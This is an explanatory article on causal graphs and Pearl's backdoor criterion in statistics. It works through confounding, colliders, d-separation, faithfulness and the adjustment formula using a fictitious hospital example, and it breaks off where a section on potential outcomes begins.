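# Causal graphs and the backdoor criterion: adjusting for confounders and the assumptions it needs

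## What a causal graph says, and how a common cause misleads

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, each arrow running from a cause to something it may affect. Researchers in medicine, economics and the social sciences draw these graphs when they want to know an effect, such as that of a drug on survival, from records of what people did rather than from an experiment. In such records, the people who took the drug usually already differed from those who did not. The backdoor criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993, is a rule for reading from the graph which of those differences a researcher has to hold fixed so that any remaining association between the drug and survival is the drug's effect.

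The backdoor criterion is a short rule with an undisputed proof, and most disagreements are about the graph a researcher applies it to. The researcher has to decide which variables to include, and a variable that nobody thought of or wrote down can make the answer wrong without leaving any trace in the data. This raises the question of how far anyone can know that the list of variables is complete.

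By convention, the supposed cause is called the *treatment*, X, and the supposed effect is called the *outcome*, Y, even when the cause is a fertilizer or a habit.

### A hospital where the treated die more often

Imagine a hospital with 1,000 patients who all have the same disease. (The hospital is fictitious, and the numbers are round on purpose.) On admission a doctor grades each patient as mild or severe, and there are 500 of each. Some patients then get a drug and some do not, as their doctors see fit. A month later the count looks like this:

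| | Treated | Of whom died | Untreated | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug looks harmful in the bottom row because 33% of treated patients die, against 18% of untreated patients. Yet mild patients do better on the drug than off it, and so do severe ones. The totals hide the drug's effect because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, which make up 80% of the treated group but only 20% of the untreated group. The 33% is therefore an average that weights the severe death rate four times as heavily as the mild one (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%), while the 18% has the opposite weights (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%).

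Severity here is a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and outcome. It makes doctors reach for the drug and it also kills patients, and that would make the drug and death go together even if the drug were a sugar pill. As a graph:

```
          severity (Z)
          /          \
         v            v
  treatment (X) ---> death (Y)
```

The finer breakdown is not always the right one. Suppose the same table came from a study that graded severity a day after giving the drug, and the drug itself made some mild cases severe. Making patients severe is then part of the drug's effect, so the bottom row is the fair comparison (provided nothing else set the two groups apart), and the drug raises the death rate. The numbers are the same as before, but the arrow now runs from treatment to severity instead of from severity to treatment.

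Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that confounders cannot be defined in purely statistical terms. Many researchers had hoped to define a confounder as a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome, but any intermediate step on the way from treatment to outcome also fits that definition. Calling a variable a confounder is a claim about causes, which cannot be settled from frequencies alone.

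### Arrows, and the arrows left out

The variables in a causal graph are its *nodes*. Drawing an arrow between two nodes assumes little. Feeney, Hartwig and Davies (2025), in *How to use directed acyclic graphs*, a guide for clinical researchers, take an arrow to mean that for at least one person in the population, changing the variable at the tail would change the variable at the head. The arrow doesn't specify the effect's size or shape, or whether it helps or harms, and the effect may differ from person to person. Pearl's reading is weaker still, but it is enough for adjustment. He takes the arrow to mean a *possible* influence, whose strength may turn out to be zero once the data are in.

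An arrow stands for a direct effect, but "direct" is relative to the other variables in the diagram. In *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999) use antihistamines and asthma as an example. An arrow from antihistamines to asthma means only that the diagram omits the steps in between, such as a change in how the upper airways catch and clear antigens.

Causes come before their effects, so following the arrows can never lead back to the starting point. This is why the graph is called a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. When two things affect each other over time, like a dose and a symptom, the researcher draws each of them once per time point. For example, Monday's symptom affects Tuesday's dose, which affects Wednesday's symptom.

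The strong claims in a causal graph are its missing arrows. A researcher who leaves out an arrow from one variable to another asserts that the first has no direct effect on the second for anyone. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls these claims "negative causal assertions" and treats them as the substance of a diagram.

Greenland, Pearl and Robins imagine a study of first-graders with five variables: air pollution, sex, bronchial reactivity, antihistamine use and asthma. Their graph has seven arrows, and one could add four more without creating a loop. Each of those four missing arrows is an assumption that one variable does not directly affect another. Pollution has no arrow to asthma, for instance, so it can cause asthma only through bronchial reactivity or antihistamine use. Sex has no arrow to antihistamine use, so it can affect that use only through bronchial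 reactivity. Someone who knows the schools might object that those in polluted districts keep children indoors on bad days, which would reduce their exposure to pollution and, separately, to allergens. If so, the graph needs another node, with arrows to both pollution and asthma.

The hospital graph has an arrow between every pair of its variables, but it can still be missing a fourth node. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, require a causal DAG to include any shared cause of variables in the graph. Anyone who draws only severity, treatment and death is therefore claiming that nothing else affects both the doctors' decisions and survival. If doctors avoid giving the drug to frail patients, and frail patients die more often at every grade of severity, then the three-node graph is wrong, and the drug looks better in the upper rows of the table than it really is. Researchers usually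 write U for an unmeasured confounder like frailty. Much of any argument over an observational study is about whether such a confounder exists.

### One equation for each variable

To get from a picture to a calculation, Pearl reads each node as an equation. With Z for severity, the hospital graph becomes:

Z = f_Z(u_Z)

X = f_X(Z, u_X)

Y = f_Y(Z, X, u_Y)

The right side of each equation contains the variable's direct causes, which are the nodes with arrows into it, and a *disturbance* u that combines everything else, such as which doctor was on duty, how the patient slept, and luck. We don't have to specify the functions, but here is one version that would produce the table, give or take chance. For each patient, u_X is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A mild patient gets the drug if u_X is below 0.2, and a severe patient gets it if u_X is below 0.8. Then u_Y is drawn in the same way, and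 the patient dies if it is below the death rate for their severity and treatment, which ranges from 0.05 for a mild patient on the drug to 0.50 for a severe patient without it.

The equals sign in a causal equation marks an assignment, in which the right side determines the left. Pearl illustrates this with a disease x and a symptom y, related by y = βx + u. Algebra allows us to rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom produces the disease. The arrow in the diagram, from x to y, records the direction of the assignment.

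The disturbances must also be independent of one another. If frailty is part of both u_X and u_Y, for example, they are not independent. In such a case, Pearl says to take the shared factor out of the disturbances and give it its own node, whether or not anyone has measured it.

Given independent disturbances and no loops, a useful property follows, the *causal Markov condition*. Among cases that share the values of a variable's direct causes, that variable is independent of everything it does not itself affect. Put as a formula, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on the variable's direct causes. For the hospital:

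P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | z, x)

Any joint distribution of three variables can be factored this way, so no data on severity, treatment and death could contradict the hospital graph. A graph with missing arrows is easier to test. In the chain Z → X → Y, which has no arrow from Z directly to Y, Z must be independent of Y among cases with the same X, and a researcher can check this in data.

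### Seeing a treatment and setting it

Ice cream sales and crime rise and fall together, and hot weather is the usual explanation. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, point out that, by common sense, we would not expect an intervention on ice cream sales to reduce crime. Seeing high sales is a reason to expect more crime, but forcing sales up should change crime little, if at all.

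P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of the outcome among the cases where X happens to equal x. The bottom row of the hospital table gives P(death | X = treated) as 33%. Pearl introduced P(Y | do(x)) for the distribution of the outcome if somebody set X to x for the whole population. No cell of the table gives P(death | do(treated)) directly.

The equations define it. To work out do(x), delete the equation for X, write X = x in its place, leave all the other equations alone, and find the distribution of Y that results. Under do(treated), the hospital's patients arrive mild or severe as before, every one of them gets the drug whatever the grade, and death then depends on severity, drug and u_Y by the same rule as ever. In the diagram, the arrow from severity into treatment disappears. In the formula, the factor P(x | z) drops out:

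P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) · P(y | z, x)

This describes a population in which half the cases are mild, half are severe, and everyone gets the drug, unlike the group that actually got it, which was mostly severe. The death rate in this population is 22.5%, against 30% if nobody gets the drug.

The *total effect* of X on Y is how P(Y | do(x)) changes as x changes, through every causal route. Researchers often summarize it as the difference in the average outcome between two settings of X, or as a ratio. Pearl borrows an example from the statistician William Cochran, in which farmers fumigate the soil to raise their oat yields. The fumigant controls eelworms and may also help or harm the oats in other ways. A farmer deciding whether to fumigate needs to know only the combined effect. Last year's eelworm population is a confounder in this example, because the farmers insist on using it to choose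 which plots to fumigate.

Deleting one equation and keeping the others makes sense only if the others would stay the same. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and note that it can fail, because giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how the outcome is measured. Suppose the hospital's doctors watch patients more closely when they choose the drug themselves than when a rule requires it for everyone. Then the death rates in the table apply only to treatment the doctors chose, and a policy of treating everyone would produce different rates, even though the arrows in the graph would be the same.

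Greenland and colleagues give a quick test for confounding, which is to erase every arrow that leaves the treatment, so that it has no effects, and see whether an open path still runs from it to the outcome. (Some paths are closed, meaning they transmit no association, and holding a variable fixed can close a path or open one.) In the hospital example, erasing treatment → death leaves the open path treatment ← severity → death, so there is confounding. The crude comparison mixes the drug's effect, which lowers deaths, with the association through severity, which makes the treated group look worse by more than enough to hide the benefit. If the doctors had favoured severe patients slightly less, the two could have cancelled exactly, and treated and untreated patients would have died at the same rate even though the drug worked.

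An experimenter can carry out the deletion physically by tossing a coin for each patient and giving the drug on heads. The equation for X becomes X = coin, which removes the arrows into treatment from severity, frailty, the doctor's mood, and every other cause, including those nobody has thought of. About half the mild patients and half the severe ones get the drug, so apart from chance, the treated and untreated groups differ only by the drug and its effects. Randomized trials are trusted because the experimenter does not need a list of confounders.

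Greenland and Pearl add a qualification for trials on people. A coin flip determines only which treatment patients are assigned, and some skip doses or drop out. The treatment they actually take still has arrows into it from whatever affects compliance, so only the assignment is free of confounding, and only if it is random. If the researchers use age to decide who gets which treatment, age is a cause of assignment, and if age also affects survival, it is a confounder.

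### From guinea pigs to epidemiology

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the earliest diagrams of this kind. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, dates the method to 1918 and works through Wright's 1920 attempt to find how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat colour comes from heredity and how much from the environment. Wright drew arrows to each animal's coat from its genes, the environment it shared with its litter, and irregularities of development, and gave each arrow an unknown coefficient. To get the correlation between two relatives, he multiplied the coefficients along each path connecting them and added the products. Mendel's laws gave some of the coefficients, and he calculated the rest from measured correlations. In a randomly mating stock, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and developmental irregularity for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the shared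 environment.

For several decades, very few people took notice of Wright's diagrams. One obvious reason is the influence of Karl Pearson, the dominant statistician of the time, who regarded causation as merely the special case of perfect correlation. Dong finds this explanation too simple on its own, and adds that the diagrams were a strange formalism whose power nobody had yet shown rigorously and that statisticians were not yet used to thinking in models. The critics who did respond accused Wright of claiming to derive causes from correlations alone. According to Pearl (2022), in *Causal Inference*, an interview about the field's history, Wright replied that his conclusions came from correlations and causal assumptions together, which is still the position today.

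Sociologists rediscovered path diagrams in the 1960s. By then, economists had independently developed the idea of intervention. In 1943, Trygve Haavelmo interpreted an economic equation as describing a hypothetical experiment, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented price fixing by deleting an equation from the model. In the early 1990s, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines represented this deletion as removing arrows from a graph. Wang and colleagues point out that the epidemiologist James Robins had already published the resulting formula in 1986, in a different notation.

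Pearl introduced the backdoor criterion in a four-page comment on *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* by Spiegelhalter, Dawid, Lauritzen and Cowell (1993). He published the full treatment in *Biometrika* in 1995. By Pearl's account, Philip Dawid overruled all the negative reviewers to print it. In the 1995 paper, Pearl tests whether a given set of assumptions is enough to compute an effect, and leaves it to people who know the subject to judge whether the assumptions are true.

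Epidemiologists adopted causal graphs early. In 1999 Greenland, Pearl and Robins introduced them in the journal *Epidemiology* and used them to show that the textbook criteria for recognizing a confounder could fail when a study had several candidates. The graphs have since become common in health research, but Feeney and colleagues cite a review of 234 articles with DAGs in which relatively few reported key information about the graphs.

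## How conditioning closes some paths and opens others

Apart from chance, two variables in a causal graph can be associated only if an open path links them. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether it is open depends on how the arrows meet at each node along it and on which variables the researcher conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, for example by looking at the hospital's severe patients separately from its mild ones.

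Two arrows can meet at a node in three ways: they run straight through it (a *chain*), both leave it (a *fork*), or both point into it (a *collider*). In *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, a guide for psychologists, Rohrer (2018) breaks even long paths down into these structures, so rules for the three of them are enough for any graph.

### Chains and forks

A chain has the form X → Z → Y. Suppose that arriving late at the hospital makes the disease worse, and that doctors prescribe by severity:

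delay → severity → drug

Patients who arrive late get the drug more often because more of them are severely ill. But if the doctors never learn of the delay, they give the drug to 80% of severely ill patients, whether those patients arrived early or late. Conditioning on severity, the middle node, therefore closes the chain from delay to drug.

A fork has the form X ← Z → Y, like drug ← severity → death. Suppose the drug is a sugar pill, so that the fork is the only path between drug and death, and 10% of mild patients and 50% of severe ones die whether or not they take it. Doctors give it to 400 severe patients, of whom 200 die, and 100 mild ones, of whom 10 die, so 42% of the treated group dies. In the untreated group, with 100 severe patients and 400 mild ones, 18% die. The useless pill seems to more than double the risk of death, but within each grade of severity, treated and untreated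 patients die at the same rate.

The algebra behind this is short. With no arrow from X to Y, the factorization for the fork is

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | z)

To condition on Z = z, divide by P(z):

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

The joint probability is now the product of the two separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence. In the hospital, the treated group differed from the untreated group only in its share of severe cases. Among patients with the same severity, that difference is gone, so knowing who took the pill doesn't help predict who will die.

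For the chain X → Z → Y, the factorization is P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | z). Since P(x) · P(z | x) equals P(z) · P(x | z), this is the same as the fork's formula. The chain and the fork therefore imply the same independence, and no table of frequencies for the three variables can distinguish them. Wang and colleagues call such graphs *Markov equivalent*. The difference still matters in practice because conditioning on Z removes confounding in a fork, but removes some of the effect in a chain from treatment to outcome.

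### Colliders

In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the middle node is a shared effect. The path is closed, and conditioning on Z opens it. The joint distribution factorizes as P(x) · P(y) · P(z | x, y). Summing over z leaves P(x) · P(y), so X and Y are independent even though they share an effect.

Conditioning on the effect changes that. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*, has the example of a graduate school that admits students for either high grades or special musical talent. Suppose that 400 people apply, that each trait is as likely as the toss of a fair coin, and that the two tosses are independent:

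| | Musical | Not musical |
|---|---|---|
| High grades | 100, admitted | 100, admitted |
| Low grades | 100, admitted | 100, rejected |

Half of the musical applicants have high grades, and so do half of the unmusical ones. Of the 300 students the school admits, 200 have high grades, so an admitted student has high grades with probability 2/3. That probability is 1/2 for admitted students who are musical and 1 for those who are not, because unmusical applicants need high grades to be admitted. Music and grades are therefore negatively associated among admitted students, though neither affects the other and they have no common cause. The association arises because the school rejects the 100 applicants with neither trait.

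Conditioning on Z gives P(x, y | z) = P(x) · P(y) · P(z | x, y) / P(z). The factor P(z | x, y) contains both x and y, so in general the expression does not split into one part for x and one for y.

The strength and sign of the new association depend on how the causes combine. Greenland and Pearl let A and B each be 0 or 1 and set C = A + B. Among people with C = 1, exactly one of A and B is 1, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated. If a school instead took only applicants with both traits or neither, the association among its students would be perfectly positive. The causes can also stay independent at one value of the common effect. Suppose a school admits applicants who pass both a grades test and a music test, and luck affects each test separately. The two traits then stay independent among those admitted but become associated among those rejected.

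Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946, and researchers in artificial intelligence call it "explaining away". Someone who sees wet pavement may suspect rain or a sprinkler, and becomes more confident that it rained after learning that the sprinkler was off. Many people accept this example but still resist the general point. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, complained that experienced reviewers at reputable journals were rejecting papers because they did not believe such a bias could arise.

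A researcher can also condition on a collider unintentionally. Anyone using only the school's own records has already conditioned on admission, because those records cover only admitted students. Greenland and Pearl make the same point about any study. Its data include only the people selected into it, so if several causes affect selection, those causes may be associated only in the data.

Conditioning on an *effect* of a collider also partly opens the path. Suppose the school has a newsletter, and 80% of admitted applicants subscribe to it, along with 40% of rejected ones. A researcher who studies only subscribers finds 160 musical people and 120 unmusical people, with 80 in each group having high grades, so the probability of high grades is 1/2 for musical subscribers and 2/3 for unmusical ones. Among admitted students, the probabilities were 1/2 and 1, and among all applicants they were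 equal. The more accurately subscribing indicates admission, the closer the result comes to conditioning on admission itself.

Chen and Pearl give an example in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*. If height and education both raise salary, then seeing that a short person owns a Ferrari is a reason to think they are well educated.

### The rule for a whole graph

In a larger graph, two variables may have many paths between them, and conditioning on one variable can close some of these and open others. *d-separation* is the rule that keeps track (the *d* stands for "directional"). A set of variables S *blocks* a path if at least one node on the path meets either of these conditions:

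- the node is the middle of a chain or a fork on that path, and it is in S;
- the node is a collider on that path, and neither it nor any of its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or indirectly) is in S.

S *d-separates* X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Blocking a path at one node is enough, however long the path is. If S is empty, only colliders block paths.

A variable is a collider only relative to a path. Suppose that severity in the hospital depends on age as well as on delay, and that the doctors consider both severity and age when they prescribe. (Part of a graph by Greenland and Pearl has this shape.)

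```
  delay ----> severity <---- age
                  |           |
                  v           |
                drug <--------+
```

Two paths connect delay with the drug. Severity is the middle of a chain on delay → severity → drug, and a collider on delay → severity ← age → drug.

| Conditioned on | delay → severity → drug | delay → severity ← age → drug | Delay and drug |
|---|---|---|---|
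| Nothing | open | closed | connected |
| Severity | closed | open | connected |
| Age | open | closed | connected |
| Severity and age | closed | closed | d-separated |

Conditioning on severity alone was enough when the doctors ignored age, but it is not enough now that age affects what they prescribe. Delay and age both make severe illness more likely, so among severe patients, those who came promptly are more likely to be old. A prompt arrival therefore predicts the prescription, even though the doctors still know nothing about delay.

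If S d-separates X from Y in a graph, then X and Y are independent given S in every distribution that factorizes according to the graph. Verma and Pearl (2013) proved this in *Causal Networks*, a paper that dates from 1988. The theorem holds whatever functions the equations use and however the disturbances are distributed, so a researcher can list the independences before collecting any data. The causal Markov condition directly states only that a variable is independent of the variables it does not affect, given its direct causes. Researchers can use d-separation to find all the other independences that follow from that condition.

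The second half of the theorem shows that the list is complete. If S does not d-separate X from Y, at least one distribution that fits the graph has X and Y associated given S. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, conclude that no method could find further independences from the arrows alone. They also turn the rule into an algorithm. It first marks every node that is in S or has a descendant in S. Then it walks outward from X, passing through a collider only if the collider is marked, and through any other node only if that node is not in S. S d-separates X from every node the walk cannot reach. The running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows, so the algorithm is practical for large graphs.

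For checking a graph by hand, Pearl describes an equivalent test by the statistician Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues, which does away with the two conditions:

1. Delete every node except X, Y, the members of S, and the causes of any of these, direct or indirect.
2. Draw a line between any two remaining nodes that both have an arrow into the same node.
3. Remove all the arrowheads.
4. S d-separates X from Y if every route between them in the resulting diagram passes through S.

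People call the diagram a *moral graph* because step 2 "marries" the parents of a shared child. To test whether severity separates delay from the drug, we keep all four nodes, since age and delay are causes of severity, and we join age and delay because they share that child. The route delay – age – drug then avoids severity, so severity alone does not separate delay from the drug. If S also includes age, no such route remains, so severity and age together separate them. To test whether delay and age are independent without conditioning, we keep only those two nodes. This removes severity, so nothing connects them and they are independent.

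The shortcut works because of step 1. A collider that this step deletes is not in S and has no descendant in S, so it was already closed. A collider that remains is open if it or one of its descendants is in S. Otherwise, it affects X or Y through a chain of arrows that contains no variable in S, and that chain provides an open route around the collider.

### When an open path carries no association

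Two variables are independent if every path between them is closed, but they can also be independent when paths are open, because the associations along two open paths can cancel. In the hospital example, this would happen if the doctors gave the drug to 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones (instead of 80% and 20%), with the same death rates for each grade and treatment as in the original table. The treated group would then have 300 severe patients, of whom 120 die, and 200 mild ones, of whom 10 die. In the untreated group, 100 of 200 severe patients and 30 of 300 mild ones die. Each group loses 130 of its 500 patients, so treatment and death are independent in the totals, although the drug saves lives in both grades and both paths between treatment and death are open.

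To infer closed paths from independence, a researcher has to rule out such cases by assuming *faithfulness*. This means that the distribution has no independences except those that d-separation implies. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) describes the graph of a faithful distribution as a "perfect combinatorial representation" of its independences.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation takes a remarkable coincidence. Meek (2013) made this precise for variables with a finite number of values in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, a paper from 1995. Any independence that d-separation does not imply holds only where the probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation. The solutions of such an equation take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a line takes up no area on a page. A graph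 has only finitely many of these extra independences, so together they take up no volume either. If the probabilities are drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of an unfaithful result is zero. In the hospital, with equal numbers of mild and severe patients and of treated and untreated ones, the cancellation happens only at exactly 60%.

The first of two good replies is that near-cancellation is much more common than exact cancellation, and we cannot tell the two apart in real data. If the doctors treated 61% of severe patients and 39% of mild ones, the death rates would be 26.35% and 25.6%. In a study of 1,000 patients, chance alone typically shifts such a difference by nearly 3 percentage points. Meek suggested that near violations were the interesting problem for anyone learning a graph from data. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) treats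 the unfaithful cases of linear models as surfaces in the space of coefficients and puts bounds on the volume close to them. Wang and colleagues, drawing on that work, note that this volume can be substantial even though the surfaces have zero volume.

The other reply is that some cancellations are not coincidences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives an example in which Suzy may throw a rock at a window, and Billy will throw his if she doesn't. Suzy's throw breaks the window along one path and prevents Billy's throw along another, so the window breaks whether or not she throws. Billy is a backup, and people build backups to get this result. A good thermostat likewise hides the effect of the weather on a room's temperature.

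Conditioning on severity to remove confounding relies on closed paths carrying no association. This holds for every distribution that fits the graph, so the adjustment does not require faithfulness. A researcher needs faithfulness to conclude from a lack of association in the data that an arrow is missing.

### Adding up paths in linear models

If every equation is linear and the disturbances are independent, we can also calculate how much association each path carries. We first rescale every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each arrow then has a *standardized coefficient*, the number of standard deviations the variable at its head moves when the variable at its tail rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. To get the correlation between any two variables, we multiply the coefficients along each path between them that has no collider, then add the products.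 Sewall Wright used this rule on his guinea pigs, and *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) contains a modern proof.

Suppose a hospital varies the dose of a drug and records how long patients stay. Severity raises the dose with a coefficient of 0.6 and lengthens the stay with a coefficient of 0.5, and the dose shortens the stay with a coefficient of −0.2. The path dose → stay contributes −0.2 to the correlation between dose and stay, and the path dose ← severity → stay contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The correlation is therefore +0.1, which makes a helpful drug look slightly harmful. If the drug's coefficient were −0.3, the correlation would be zero.

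Conditioning has a formula too. For standardized variables, the slope of Y on X among cases with the same Z is

(r_XY − r_YZ · r_XZ) / (1 − r_XZ²)

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Wright's rule supplies all three. The correlation of dose with severity is 0.6. That of stay with severity is 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.38, from the direct path and the one through dose. The slope is then (0.1 − 0.38 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.2, which is the drug's true coefficient.

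Researchers can use d-separation to predict which regression slopes will be zero. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, does this for a regression with several explanatory variables. If the relationships in the graph with delay, age and severity were linear, a regression of the dose on all three would give delay a coefficient of zero, because severity and age together d-separate it from the dose. Researchers can compare such predictions with data to check the graph.

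Chen and Pearl apply the same arithmetic to the collider X → Z ← Y, with coefficients a and b. The only path between X and Y crosses a collider, so their correlation is 0. Among cases with the same Z, their covariance is 0 − ab, which is −0.36 if both coefficients are 0.6. If Z also affects another variable W with a coefficient of 0.5, and we condition on W instead, the covariance is smaller in size. X and Y each have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with W, so their covariance is −0.09. Conditioning on W, like conditioning on the newsletter, opens the path only partially.

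Conditioning on an effect of the middle node also closes a chain or a fork, but only partly. Pearl's *Linear Models* shows this for a chain, and the calculation is the same for a fork. Suppose that severity affects both dose and stay with a coefficient of 0.8, and that dose has no effect on stay. Dose and stay then have a correlation of 0.64. Conditioning on true severity would reduce the slope of stay on dose to zero. But doctors record a grade, which is an imperfect measure of true severity. If the grade's correlation with true severity is 0.8, conditioning on the grade leaves a slope of 0.39, about three-fifths of the original association.

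## The backdoor criterion and the adjustment formula

A *backdoor path* is a path from treatment to outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, such as drug ← severity → death. Any association it carries has nothing to do with the treatment's effects, because those all travel along arrows that leave the treatment. The backdoor criterion is a pair of conditions on a set of variables Z, which may be empty. Z satisfies the criterion for the effect of X on Y if

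- no variable in Z is a descendant of X (the *no-descendants condition*), and
- Z blocks every backdoor path from X to Y (the *blocking condition*).

Pearl proved that whenever both conditions hold,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

This is the *adjustment formula*. For each value z, it takes the cases with that value that received treatment x and finds the share with outcome y. It then multiplies each share by the proportion of the whole population with that value of z and adds up the products. The right side contains no "do", so a researcher can calculate it from observational data. Statisticians were already using this calculation, which epidemiologists call standardization. Pearl showed how to tell from a graph which sets Z it works for.

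### The hospital's death rates, adjusted

Severity satisfies both conditions in the hospital example. The drug does not affect a grade that doctors assign on admission, and the only backdoor path runs through severity. Half the patients are mild and half are severe, so the formula gives the same rates as deleting the equation for treatment did earlier:

- if everyone got the drug: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5% would die;
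- if nobody got it: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% would die.

Treating all 1,000 patients instead of none would therefore save 75 lives.

The crude rates average the same four death rates with different weights. In symbols,

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

which differs from the adjustment formula only in having P(z | x) where the formula has P(z).

| | Weight on mild | Weight on severe | Death rate |
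|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, crude | 0.2 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Treated, adjusted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Untreated, crude | 0.8 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Untreated, adjusted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |

After splitting the patients by severity, a researcher corrects the comparison by weighting the results in the treated and untreated groups by the severity mix of the whole hospital. Recombining the treated patients in their own proportions would give 33% again.

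When the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the formula reduces to the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and Z, as Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016) show in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*. In the earlier example, where severity raised the drug dose and lengthened the hospital stay, this coefficient was −0.2, the drug's true effect.

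### Why the formula works

Imagine that somebody sets everyone's treatment to x. The rules of probability hold in that population as in any other, so we can split its outcomes by Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x))

Both factors on the right still contain a "do". Each condition of the criterion removes one of them.

The no-descendants condition implies that P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Setting X replaces the equation for X and leaves every other equation unchanged. The equations for Z and its ancestors determine the value of Z. If Z is not a descendant of X, then X is not one of those ancestors, so setting X cannot change Z. In the hospital example, doctors' decisions about the drug don't affect how ill patients were when they arrived.

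The blocking condition gives P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). To see why, add a node F to the graph, with a single arrow into X. F records whether X arose in the usual way or somebody set it from outside. The equation we want then amounts to the claim that F is independent of Y among cases with the same X and Z. Every path from F to Y must pass through X, and it can leave X in two ways:

- F → X → … → Y. Here X is the middle of a chain, so conditioning on X closes the path.
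- F → X ← … Y. Here X is a collider, so conditioning on X opens the path at that point. The rest of it is a backdoor path, which Z blocks.

Conditioning on X could also open a collider further along a backdoor path, if a chain of arrows leads from that collider to X. But that chain, followed backward from X, is the start of another backdoor path, which Z must also block. F and Y are therefore independent given X and Z, so among cases with the same Z, the outcome has the same distribution whether we observe X to be x or set it to x. Substituting both results into the sum gives the adjustment formula.

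In the earlier variant, the doctors grade severity a day after giving a drug that makes some mild cases severe. The graph then has no backdoor path, so any set meets the blocking condition, and P(y | do(x), z) is still P(y | x, z). But P(z | do(x)) is no longer P(z). If everyone took the drug, 80% of patients would be severe, and if nobody did, 20% would be. The correct weights are therefore those in the crude rows of the table, which give 33% and 18%. Using 0.5 and 0.5 would make a harmful drug look helpful.

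Pearl later derived the same result from the *do-calculus*, three general rules for manipulating expressions that contain "do". One rule gives the condition for exchanging an action for an observation. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates this rule as holding whenever no backdoor path remains open, given the other actions and observations. To check a set Z that contains no descendants of X, one can therefore delete every arrow leaving X, so that only the backdoor paths from X to Y remain, and see whether Z d-separates X from Y in the resulting graph.

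### The direct causes of the treatment are always enough

If a researcher has measured every direct cause of X, those variables form a valid adjustment set, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Each backdoor path starts with an arrow into X from one of these causes. The arrow points away from that cause, so it is the middle of a chain or a fork, and conditioning on it blocks the path. The set also meets the no-descendants condition, because a cause of X that was also an effect of X would create a loop.

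In *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion*, Maathuis and Colombo (2015) point out one exception, a graph in which Y is a direct cause of X. No set can block a path that consists of the single arrow X ← Y. But X cannot affect Y in such a graph, so P(y | do(x)) is just P(y).

This result means that a researcher who knows everything that determined the treatment does not need to know what affects the outcome. If the hospital had a written rule that set each patient's chance of getting the drug by severity alone, severity would be a valid adjustment set by design. When doctors use their own judgement, the direct causes of treatment include anything they noticed at the bedside, and they do not record all of it.

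### A valid set can leave out the common cause

Blocking a path at any one node is enough, so a researcher does not always need to measure the confounder itself. In a comment printed with Pearl's 1995 paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth noted that it is enough to observe either the common cause or a variable between it and the treatment or outcome.

Suppose that frail patients die more often, and that the doctors take frailty into account only through a score in the patient's chart:

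drug ← score ← frailty → death

Conditioning on the score closes this path, even if the score is a poor measure of frailty. In the earlier example of dose and length of stay, conditioning on an inaccurate grade left about three-fifths of the spurious association, because the doctors were responding to severity itself. If they had set the dose by the grade alone, conditioning on it would have removed all of the spurious association, however inaccurate the grade was.

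Pearl gives a larger example with two unmeasured common causes. Here it is with the variables renamed to fit the hospital:

```
       wealth            genes
       /    \            /    \
      v      v          v      v
 insurance     severity     heart disease
      \        /      \        /
       v      v        v      v
         drug  ------>  death
```

Severity alone is not a valid adjustment set. It is a collider between wealth and genes, so conditioning on it opens the path drug ← insurance ← wealth → severity ← genes → heart disease → death. Adding either insurance or heart disease (as recorded on admission) to the set blocks this path. Severity and insurance are therefore a valid set, as are severity and heart disease, and neither set requires measuring wealth or genes. A later section covers how to search for such sets in larger graphs.

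### The same assumption in terms of potential outcomes

Many statisticians and economists derive the adjustment formula without a graph. They define two *potential outcomes* for each patient, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. A researcher sees at most one of the two for any patient, which is often called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

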